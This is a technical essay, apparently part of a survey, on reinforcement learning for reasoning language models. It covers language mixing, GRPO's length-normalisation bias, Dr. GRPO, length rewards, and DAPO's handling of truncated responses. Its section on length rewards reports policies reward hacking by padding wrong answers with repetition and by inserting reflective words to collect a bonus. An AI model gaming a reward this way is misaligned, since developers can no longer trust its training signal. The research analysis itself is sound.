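The conclusion doesn't follow from that comparison, because difficult puzzles could cause both the foreign words and the wrong answers. Suppose a policy uses Chinese in 5% of its responses to easy puzzles and 30% of its responses to hard ones, and that it solves 90% of the easy puzzles and 30% of the hard ones whatever language it uses. With equal numbers of each, responses containing Chinese will be right 39% of the time and the rest 65%, even though using Chinese has no effect on accuracy.

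In the same analysis, Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "recheck" also scored poorly, and they suggest that the word signals uncertainty about the answer. A switch into Chinese could signal uncertainty too. Chinese words also became more frequent over the first 1,800 training steps, which would be surprising if they were causing many failures. Longer responses may account for some of the increase, however.

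Testing whether language mixing affects accuracy requires changing the language while keeping the problem the same. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this with the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to MATH-500 problems in Chinese, but in only 0.6% of its responses to the same problems in English. The researchers then prevented the model from using any English words in its responses to the Chinese versions, but still allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems.

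On 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. Li and colleagues think this is because the model was better at these problems in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. The result also partly answers the objection that blocking a model's preferred word might hurt its reasoning whatever the language. If that were the whole explanation, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

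The researchers tested individual language switches by generating responses with and without a switch at a given point. They included natural switches and ones they forced where the model could plausibly have continued in either language. At 2,670 such points in the examination problems, switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct in 76% of cases, helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. The researchers then trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and using it raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the examination problems. These gains were modest and varied considerably between data splits.

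Li and colleagues describe language mixing as a deliberate strategy, but their evidence doesn't fully support that claim. They show that a model that has learned to mix languages can do worse when it is suddenly prevented from doing so. This is compatible with DeepSeek's test, in which a model trained with a language reward did about as well in mathematics as one trained without it, since a model trained with the reward has thousands of steps to adapt.

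Their evidence that reinforcement learning encourages language mixing is weaker. They examined checkpoints from Tina, an open project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with GRPO. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% before training to 100% by step 1,800. Before training, mixed responses scored higher on average than single-language ones (0.438 versus 0.281), but at step 1,200 they scored lower (0.555 versus 0.611). The published shares are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, the single-language average at step 1,200 comes from only nine responses, and the other comparisons also rely on small samples.

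Li and colleagues also found that R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account. On Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses switched languages, compared with 27.1% of R1's. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, 0.82% compared with 0.38%. They suggest their finding may differ from DeepSeek's because they had each model always choose its most likely next token.

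*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that correct answers were more likely when the model reasoned mainly in English, and when it switched languages at the start of its reasoning. These are correlations too, and they may mostly reflect how good the models are at English. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) tested a training method that samples reasoning in several languages for each question. Adding this to GSPO, a variant of GRPO, raised average accuracy on a multilingual maths benchmark by 6.6%. The combination beat ordinary GRPO by only 1.3%, however, because GSPO alone scored lower than GRPO.

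### When the policy abandons the user's language

The models in these experiments are strong in both English and Chinese. Switching helps much more when the question is in a language the model is weaker in. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls the result "cross-lingual collapse", in which the policy stops reasoning in the user's language and switches to the main language of its pre-training, usually English.

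The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained small models on each version with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. After training on Ukrainian, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian and 96.8% in English. Its accuracy on Ukrainian questions rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, most steeply as it switched to English. The same model continued to write mostly in Chinese when trained on Chinese questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept writing in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose by only 4.9 points.

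Harder problems could trigger the collapse. The Qwen model still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K. When the researchers added harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, that share fell to 14.5%. On Korean MATH-500 problems, it fell to 2.1%. Accuracy on those problems was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on GSM8K alone.

When a model switches to English during training, most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from an ability it already had in English. Before training, OLMo-2-7B solved 35.8% of one set of problems in English but not in Chinese. It switched almost entirely to English while training on the Chinese versions, and that share fell to 9.9%. The accuracy reward raised accuracy, but a Chinese speaker would have to read English to check the reasoning.

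### What other recipes reward, and what it costs

Several open reproductions, including SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, gave no reward for keeping to one language. This is a reasonable choice for English maths problems if the only goal is accuracy, since English is usually the model's strongest language. The main drawback is that some responses may be harder to read.

Mistral wanted its reasoning model to think in the user's language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early runs without a language constraint, the model's responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They were coherent, but Mistral thought users would dislike them. It translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. A response earned a bonus of 0.1 if a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, compared with 1.0 for a correct, well-formatted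 answer.

Mistral's algorithm keeps this bonus small because, like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by each group's standard deviation. A difference of 0.1 for language therefore counts for a ninth as much as the 0.9 for a correct answer. A classifier that assigns one label to each part of a response will also probably miss an occasional foreign word. Such words may be harmless to readers, but M-Thinker shows how far a policy can exploit this tolerance.

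*Magistral* reports that the model then followed the user's language with little switching, even in languages that were not in the translated data. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish and 63.7% in Chinese, with the other four languages in between. The language constraint may partly explain the gap, but the model Mistral started from had a similar gap.

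Comparing runs with and without a language reward gives a better estimate of how much the reward hurts performance. The first row below shows the Ukrainian experiment, where the language reward was half the share of words in Ukrainian. The other rows are from Wang and colleagues, who tested a bonus of 0.1 modelled on Mistral's and measured the share of reasoning lines in the target language. These rows average their results across French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai on a set of competition problems.

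| Model | Accuracy, no language reward | Accuracy, language reward | Share in target language, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Ukrainian | 70.9% | 62.5% | 0.3%, 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, five languages | 32.9% | 26.8% | 1.0%, 93.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, five languages | 40.0% | 31.8% | 7.3%, 98.2% |

The language reward lowered scores by six to eight points in each case, much more than DeepSeek reported for its 7-billion-parameter model. In the Ukrainian run, it roughly halved the improvement from training. The reward's exact form seems to matter less. A fixed bonus for any response of more than ten words that was at least half Ukrainian gave 62.1%. The length condition was meant to stop the policy from collecting the bonus with very short responses. Discarding responses that were mostly English and sampling again, with no language reward, gave 63.8%.

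Wang and colleagues reduced this drawback by phasing in the language requirement. They first fine-tuned the model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated into the target language. During reinforcement learning, only correct responses could earn a bonus of 0.1, and only if enough of their lines were in that language. The required share started at 10% and could rise to 95%. Every 40 steps, it increased by ten percentage points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses met it.

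With this schedule, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.0%, about the same as with no language reward, and wrote 97.5% of its lines in the target language. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3%, which recovered most of the loss. The different fine-tuning data may explain part of this, but the schedule also mattered. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of lines in the target language from the start, as DeepSeek's formula rewards the share of words, the model switched languages quickly and was less accurate throughout training.

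*LANG* (2026) takes the strictest approach and gives a reward only if the language, format and answer are all correct. This prevents a policy from earning reward for reasoning in the right language when its answer is wrong. But if a policy can solve a problem only in English, every response to the Ukrainian version will be either wrong or in the wrong language. All of them get zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from that problem.

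## Normalising the loss: why responses grow longer

DeepSeek took the growth in R1-Zero's responses during training as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Nothing in the reward function explicitly rewarded length, so the model had apparently learned on its own to check its work and try other approaches because doing so led to more correct answers. Length also rose along with reward in many reproductions, and researchers treated this as evidence that training was working.

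In March 2025, Liu and colleagues offered another explanation. The usual GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length, and they argued that this makes wrong responses longer whether or not the model is learning to reason. By the definitions used here, that growth is a loss artifact, because a long wrong answer earns no more reward than a short one.

### How the division favours long failures

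The verifier gives a single reward to the whole response, but training has to adjust the probability of every token in it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update that raises the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\,(R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big]$$

where R is the response's reward, b is the average reward in its group, and π(oₜ | q, o₍<ₜ₎) is the probability of token t given the question and the earlier tokens. Every token gets the same factor, R − b, and the length of the response appears nowhere. The GRPO loss instead averages over the tokens of each response first, so each token gets the advantage divided by the number of tokens.

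Suppose two wrong responses, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, both have an advantage of −1. If each response's loss is divided by its length, training pushes down each token with a weight of 0.002 in the short response and 0.0002 in the long one. The table compares this with dividing each response's loss by the same constant, here 5,000.

| Response | Per token, divided by own length | Total | Per token, divided by 5,000 | Total |
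|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.002 | −1 | −0.0002 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.0002 | −1 | −0.0002 | −1 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | +0.002 | +1 | +0.0002 | +0.1 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +0.0002 | +1 | +0.0002 | +1 |

When a wrong answer ends after 500 tokens, GRPO penalises the token that ends the response ten times as strongly as it would after 5,000 tokens. The policy can therefore drift towards longer wrong answers, even though the verifier gives both responses zero. Among correct responses, GRPO favours short ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. Whether the average response grows or shrinks depends on which effect is stronger.

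GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts. Measured by the total size of the advantages, a question that one of eight responses gets right counts 66% as much as one that four get right. Without the division, it would count 44% as much. Very easy questions get the same boost. This doesn't favour length directly, but failures on hard questions tend to be long, so the two biases may reinforce each other.

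Using PPO instead of GRPO does not necessarily avoid the length bias. PPO's published formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that the PPO code in five open repositories does: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. The rising length curves in the PPO-based reproductions are therefore as ambiguous as those from GRPO.

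### Dr. GRPO and its results

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, replacing the response length with a constant such as the maximum number of tokens. Its advantages are then the same as those of an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, up to a constant factor.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition maths problems with each loss, rewarding only correct answers. Responses got longer in both runs as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the benchmarks, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. For a Llama model with extra maths pre-training, reward and length also rose under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length.

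These results are good evidence that the longer responses are an artifact of the loss, since the reward was identical in both runs. But the comparison removed both divisions together, so it can't show how much of the difference came from dividing by length. The length results also appear only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

The average benchmark score is much weaker evidence for the correction. Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, averaged 51.4% over five maths benchmarks. PRIME-Zero-7B, from another open project, averaged 48.0%, and SimpleRL-Zero-7B averaged 46.6%. Oat-Zero's lead over PRIME-Zero comes entirely from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and PRIME-Zero solved 5. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero averaged 55.9% and Oat-Zero 53.5%. The projects also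 differed in data and prompts, and the published table doesn't include a model trained with the Oat-Zero recipe and ordinary GRPO.

### "Aha moments" before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also highlighted the content of R1-Zero's longer responses. An intermediate version stopped partway through a solution to reconsider its approach, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". If reinforcement learning had created this habit, that would support the view that the model was becoming more thoughtful as well as more verbose.

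Qwen base models check their own work before any such training, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues therefore gave that model 500 maths questions in R1's template. They searched the responses for words such as "recheck" and "reconsider", and had GPT-4o-mini check whether the model was reflecting on its work. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so fairly often. In one response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly every other base model they tested also reflected on its work at times.

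R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training had some effect. To test whether reflection helped, the researchers sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question that had drawn at least one reflective response. For nearly half of these questions, reflective responses were no more accurate than the rest. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may reconsider mainly when an attempt is already going badly. It could also help the policy discover solutions during training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

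Other reproductions differ on whether training makes reflective language more common. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO and raised its MATH-500 score from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the model used "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" about as often as before. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B and raised its accuracy on the 2024 examination from 2.1% to 37.1%. That model already used words suggesting reflection, verification or correction before training, and they became more common.

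The difference may come from model size or pre-training data. Yeo and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too small to develop the behaviour quickly, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen too many short solutions. They also searched a large collection of mathematical web pages for typical "aha" phrases and found many in forum threads where people try several approaches and correct each other's mistakes, so a base model could have learned the pattern there. Reinforcement learning made an existing habit more common in some of these models, but none of the experiments shows it creating the habit in a model that lacked it.

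### How much of the growth the loss explains

Liu and colleagues also measured the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero to the same 500 questions, and the results fit their theory less well than their own training runs did. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, while wrong responses went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times longer, but wrong responses should have grown faster than correct ones if the division by length had caused most of the growth.

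The comparison is not decisive. It excludes truncated responses, and R1-Zero's correct responses include answers to harder problems that its base model got wrong. A habit learned from long failures could also lengthen successes, because the policy can't reliably predict which attempts will fail. DeepSeek's published formula for R1 doesn't divide by length, and the training code is private, so outsiders cannot confirm that R1-Zero's training did.

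Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, looked for the source of the growth by leaving wrong responses out of training. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, wrong responses first shrank and then grew substantially, while correct ones grew only slightly. When they trained the model only to imitate its own correct responses, lengths stayed roughly constant. Responses grew again when the training also made wrong responses less likely.

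These results link the growth in response length to training on wrong responses. Samineni and colleagues reject DeepSeek's explanation and attribute the growth to spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens and scaling it by length. But leaving out wrong responses changes much more than the length weighting. The model trained without them solved 53.6% of the game's problems, compared with 65.9% when the same method used both correct and wrong responses and 71.4% with GRPO. Its responses may have stayed short partly because it learned less.

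Mu, Zeng and colleagues reported a related experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (June 2025). They computed advantages as usual but updated the model on only the correct responses, only the wrong ones, or both. Training on wrong responses alone raised accuracy on the 2024 examination from 28.8% to 35.0%, compared with 36.4% for training on both.

Their tests also measure length indirectly. When they cut the evaluation limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192, the model trained on wrong responses lost 5.3 points and the one trained on correct responses lost 3.8. The first model evidently relied more on long responses, as the length bias would predict. But the original model lost 9.6 points, so even training on wrong responses made the model less dependent on long ones, probably because training also had an 8,192-token limit. Mu and colleagues checked whether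 GRPO's length bias could explain their findings and report that the findings held up. Their main conclusions concern accuracy and generalisation, so the bias could still have had a real effect on length.

The KL penalty can also make responses longer. In Yeo and colleagues' run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses shortened at first and then lengthened, but never beyond the base model's length. As they lengthened, the policy's probabilities moved back towards the base model's, and the researchers suspect that the KL penalty was restoring the earlier, longer style. A plot of response length that started at the low point would resemble R1-Zero's growth on a smaller scale.

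The loss best explains why wrong responses keep lengthening after the reward has levelled off, since Dr. GRPO reduces that growth. It doesn't explain the earlier growth, when reward is still rising, because Dr. GRPO leaves that in place. DeepSeek's view is still plausible for the earlier growth, since harder problems often need more working. But a model can improve without writing longer responses. When Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, its accuracy on the 2024 examination rose from 28.7% to 39.3% while its training responses became slightly shorter. Its responses were already very long, and the researchers think training removed redundant steps.

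### The same division can make responses shorter

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (February 2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues argued that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance at each step. Their experiments were on GSPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, where they found a large effect in the opposite direction. They did not test their claim about GRPO by removing the division from it.

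GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token, and its clip function limits the update token by token. GSPO compares the probabilities of the whole response, averaged over its length, and clips the response as a unit. Developers often set a wider limit for increases in probability than for decreases. With this asymmetry, clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so the update comes mostly from correct responses. Among these, the division by length favours short ones, and the policy's responses become steadily shorter.

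To test this, Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also accepts images, with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping all other settings identical. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. They then multiplied each response's loss in GSPO by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. The table compares the two versions of GSPO on text-only models.

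| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, corrected | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four maths benchmarks | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, two examinations | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing a length bias made responses longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments, so dividing the loss by response length does not always push length in the same direction. Response length also depends on the training problems. The image model's responses became much shorter when it trained on one set of visual questions, but grew longer under ordinary GSPO when the researchers added harder maths problems.

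Many projects, including DAPO, have switched to averaging the loss over all tokens in a group, which gives every token the same weight. But if correct and wrong responses differ in length, the longer kind dominates the update, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation*. With four correct responses of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 1,500, the wrong responses get three-quarters of the total weight. Such differences in length are common. Chen and colleagues found that on MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 3,792 tokens when it was right and 10,485 when it was wrong.

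*Balanced Aggregation* averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong responses. If k of the G responses are correct, the objective is

$$J = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\sum_t \phi_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t \phi_{i,t}$$

where φ is the usual clipped term for one token, and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong responses. In the example, each side gets half the total weight, and tokens on the same side count equally.

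The researchers compared the three averages using two models and two training sets, for 500 steps each. Averaged over the four settings and six benchmarks, the results were:

| Averaging method | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across responses (GRPO) | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Over all tokens | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Separately for correct and wrong responses | 42.2% | 40.2% |

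The two methods reach nearly identical best scores, and their final scores differ by less than two points. Averaging over all tokens seems to make late training less stable. Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens works better when response lengths vary widely, and that GRPO's average works better when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but two models are not enough to test it properly.

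The derivation behind Dr. GRPO implies that long failures should carry more total weight, because they contain more tokens to correct. This weighting can be right on average and still make individual updates noisy or unstable. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents whose attempts vary greatly in length, argues for GRPO's average because a few very long attempts could otherwise dominate an update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also warns that long responses dominate an average over all tokens. This need not encourage longer responses, because if the long ones are mostly wrong, most of their weight goes towards making them less likely.

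### When the reward pays for length

All the growth described so far occurred without a reward for length. Some projects added one, hoping that longer responses would contain more reasoning, but their policies could hack this reward.

Yeo and colleagues initially wanted to stabilise length. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from another model, and when they then rewarded only correct answers, its responses grew until they hit the token limit and accuracy fell. They replaced this reward with one that depends on both correctness and length:

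$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\Big)$$

Here L is the length of the response and Lₘₐₓ is the limit of 14,336 tokens. The reward moves smoothly from r₀ for an empty response to r_L for one near the limit. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, which favours shorter responses. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, to encourage longer attempts. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

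| Length in tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

Correcting a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens without changing its length gains 10.4 points. Padding the wrong answer to 10,752 tokens, without doing any more mathematics, gains 7.1 points.

The reward stabilised training at first and improved benchmark scores. But with more training, the policy began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer new approaches. The added length is true reward hacking, because the repetition earned reward meant for further attempts at the problem. The effect was stronger when training accuracy was low, as the table would suggest, since padding is the only way to gain reward on a question the policy can't solve.

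The researchers added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response, so a single repeat loses 2 points. Responses became shorter and benchmark scores improved. The penalty worked better with a slight discount, which concentrated it on the repeated passage rather than on everything before it. The model scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with the discount and 55.7% without it. This rule catches only exact repetition, so a policy could still pad its responses by rephrasing the same point.

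The policy of *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, also repeated phrases to collect a length reward, so the developers penalised repeated three-word sequences. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), however, reports that a policy trained on format and length, without reference answers, became less repetitive. Early responses often contained stacks of answer boxes, but these disappeared within about 15 steps, and repetition stayed low afterwards. The paper measured repetition by the longest repeated passage in each response, which would also miss rephrased padding.

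A length reward can lower accuracy even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Chen and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. A correct answer therefore scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, but a wrong answer of maximum length scores almost a full point more than a very short wrong one. This reward lengthened responses faster than any other method they tried. More responses reached the length limit before finishing, and accuracy fell.

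Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage length without rewarding it, for example by training only on questions where the correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. This lengthened responses and also reduced accuracy. They discuss all these results as length hacking, but in the selection experiment the policy had no length reward to hack. The researchers had instead chosen data that made length look useful.

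Of the methods tested, only rewarding words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", with a cap at 20 occurrences, lengthened responses without a clear loss of accuracy. The cap limits how much a policy can gain by inserting these words, but the policy could still get the full bonus without checking anything.

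## Setting the token limit: what happens to responses that are cut off

Every project limits how long a response can be, because one endless response would delay the whole batch. Generation stops when a response reaches the token limit. If the response doesn't include an answer by then, the verifier has nothing to check and gives a reward of zero.

A response cut off at the token limit gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so training penalizes sound reasoning that runs too long. Suppose four of eight responses to a question are correct, two are wrong, and two are heading for the right answer when they hit the limit. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so GRPO gives each truncated response an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong ones. If the limit had been high enough for those two to finish, six responses would have been correct, and the two would each have had an advantage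 of +0.58.

A format reward can make this worse. A response cut off during its reasoning has no closing tag, so under R1-Zero's rules it would probably earn 0 in total, while a wrong answer in the correct format would earn 1.

### Rising reward without better answers

Truncation gives the policy a second way to raise its reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show this by splitting the average reward on a question into two factors:

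$$\text{average reward} = p_{\text{finished}} \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{finished}}$$

The average reward is the share of responses that end within the limit multiplied by the accuracy of those responses. If 60% finish and half of those are correct, the average reward is 0.30. If 90% finish and 40% of those are correct, it rises to 0.36, even though the finished responses are less accurate.

Skywork AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and at first about 40% of responses hit the limit. Training accuracy rose from the start, but the accuracy of responses that finished within the limit fell sharply for the first 100 steps and then slowly rose. The Skywork team attributes the early rise in training accuracy mainly to fewer responses being cut off.

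The initial fall can happen even if the policy didn't get worse at mathematics. Hard questions tend to get the longest responses, so as fewer responses are cut off, the average includes more attempts at hard questions, and those attempts are wrong more often.

Of the four explanations used here, a bug fits the false zeros best. Someone chose the limit deliberately, but the reward is wrong from the first step. The extra reward is legitimate if a policy learns to reach the right answer in fewer tokens. The policy would be hacking the reward if it learned to break off and guess just before the limit, since the guess might be right without any supporting reasoning. Researchers can't detect any of this from the reward curve alone, but they can from the clipped ratio and the accuracy of finished responses.

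### The jump in R1-Zero's curve

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped at training step 8,200 because the token limit doubled there, from 32,768 to 65,536.

Raising the token limit immediately affects only responses that would have reached the old one. A visible jump therefore suggests that a considerable share of R1-Zero's responses had been cut off. Some of the jump required no learning, because the same policy with twice the limit will write longer responses and finish more of them. The policy could then improve further as training stopped penalising long but sound reasoning. The first effect should appear at once and the second over many steps, but DeepSeek's plots of average accuracy and length can't separate them cleanly. The clipped ratio before and after step 8,200 would help distinguish them.

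The jump also conflicts with DeepSeek's description of the growth in R1-Zero's thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". DeepSeek's engineers made an external modification when they raised the token limit at step 8,200, and responses got longer as a result. This doesn't explain the growth before then, however, since a token limit can't make responses longer than they would be without one.

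Setting the limit well above the length the policy usually needs can reduce false penalties. Zhang and colleagues report that Light-R1, another reproduction, allowed 24K tokens and that its training responses settled at about 9K. For DAPO, the ByteDance project, they give a limit of 16K and a typical length of about 5K. Even with an average of 5K, though, a few responses can be much longer, and these may be attempts at the questions the policy could learn the most from.

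### DAPO's filter and penalty

In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025), the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a truncated response normally gets −1. The paper argues that this adds noise to the reward and can give the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. It proposes two remedies.

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss so that the update neither rewards nor penalises their tokens. In their experiments, this made training much more stable and raised accuracy.

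The second remedy, the soft overlong penalty, lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. For a response y of length |y|, it adds

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt]\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt]-1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

to the accuracy reward. In the published settings, the maximum length L_max is 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone L_cache covers the last 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, and its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096, or −0.5.

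| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, and shortening a response that is already under 16,384 tokens doesn't increase its reward. Longer responses are still penalized even when their reasoning is sound, but because the penalty grows gradually, the policy is rewarded for shortening a response before the answer is cut off.

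Under GRPO, a small penalty like this can dominate the training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, just as a format reward can. DAPO avoids this with a third technique, dynamic sampling, which discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new questions to fill the batch. The length penalty then applies only in groups with both correct and wrong answers.

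The project trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time. The scores are for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + looser clip on probability increases | 38 |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41 |
| + loss averaged over all tokens | 42 |
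| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

DAPO scored 50, while DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base model scored 47 with twice as many training steps. The two techniques for long responses account for nine of the 20 points DAPO gained over ordinary GRPO, but each technique's gain depends on which others were already in use. Filtering was added first, when there was most to fix, and its six-point gain equals about two of the exam's 30 problems.

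There is another reason not to credit the final score to filtering. According to the documentation for verl, the library DAPO used, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the penalty. The table does not show this, and appears to keep every technique once it is added.

### The case against masking

The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (2026), quotes that documentation and argues that the two remedies don't really overlap. ("Rollout" is another word for a sampled response.) A length penalty pushes the policy away from overlong responses, while filtering, also called masking, removes them from the loss, so the policy has no direct reason to avoid them. Filtering applies only during training, and if the finished model rambles until it runs out of tokens, the user gets no answer.

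kalomaze also argues that masking distorts the training data. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so leaving out the longest responses tilts training towards easier problems. DAPO's version adds a further inconsistency, because it calculates the group average before applying the mask. The truncated responses therefore still affect the advantages of the others, although training otherwise treats them as if they had never happened.

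Including the truncated responses in the average is useful. Suppose a group of eight has three correct responses, one wrong one and four truncated ones. The table gives the advantages under three rules, with rewards of 1 and 0.

| Response | Number | No mask | Mask after averaging (DAPO) | Mask before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.73 |
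| Truncated | 4 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

With DAPO's rule, the advantages of the four finished responses add up to +3.10. On balance, the update makes finished responses more likely, which leaves less probability for truncated ones. If the mask comes before averaging, these advantages add up to zero and this pressure disappears. DAPO's filter therefore discourages overlong responses only indirectly, through the feature that kalomaze criticises.

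kalomaze considers one defence of masking, which is that a length penalty used alongside it might shorten responses until the mask no longer has anything to remove. That could explain why the DAPO team found filtering redundant. But many public implementations, according to kalomaze, include the filter and leave out the penalty. The post's main example of the resulting damage is Open-R1, although kalomaze concedes that too many other things could have gone wrong in those runs to blame the mask with confidence.

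### What controlled tests found

He et al. had already compared all three rules. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an 8K-token limit and 16 responses per question, changing only how they treated truncated responses.

With no mask, the clipped ratio fell and overall training accuracy rose, but the accuracy of finished responses dropped sharply at first. When masking was applied before averaging, finished responses became steadily more accurate, but the clipped ratio rose and overall accuracy fell. Masking after averaging gave results in between, as the advantages in the table would suggest.

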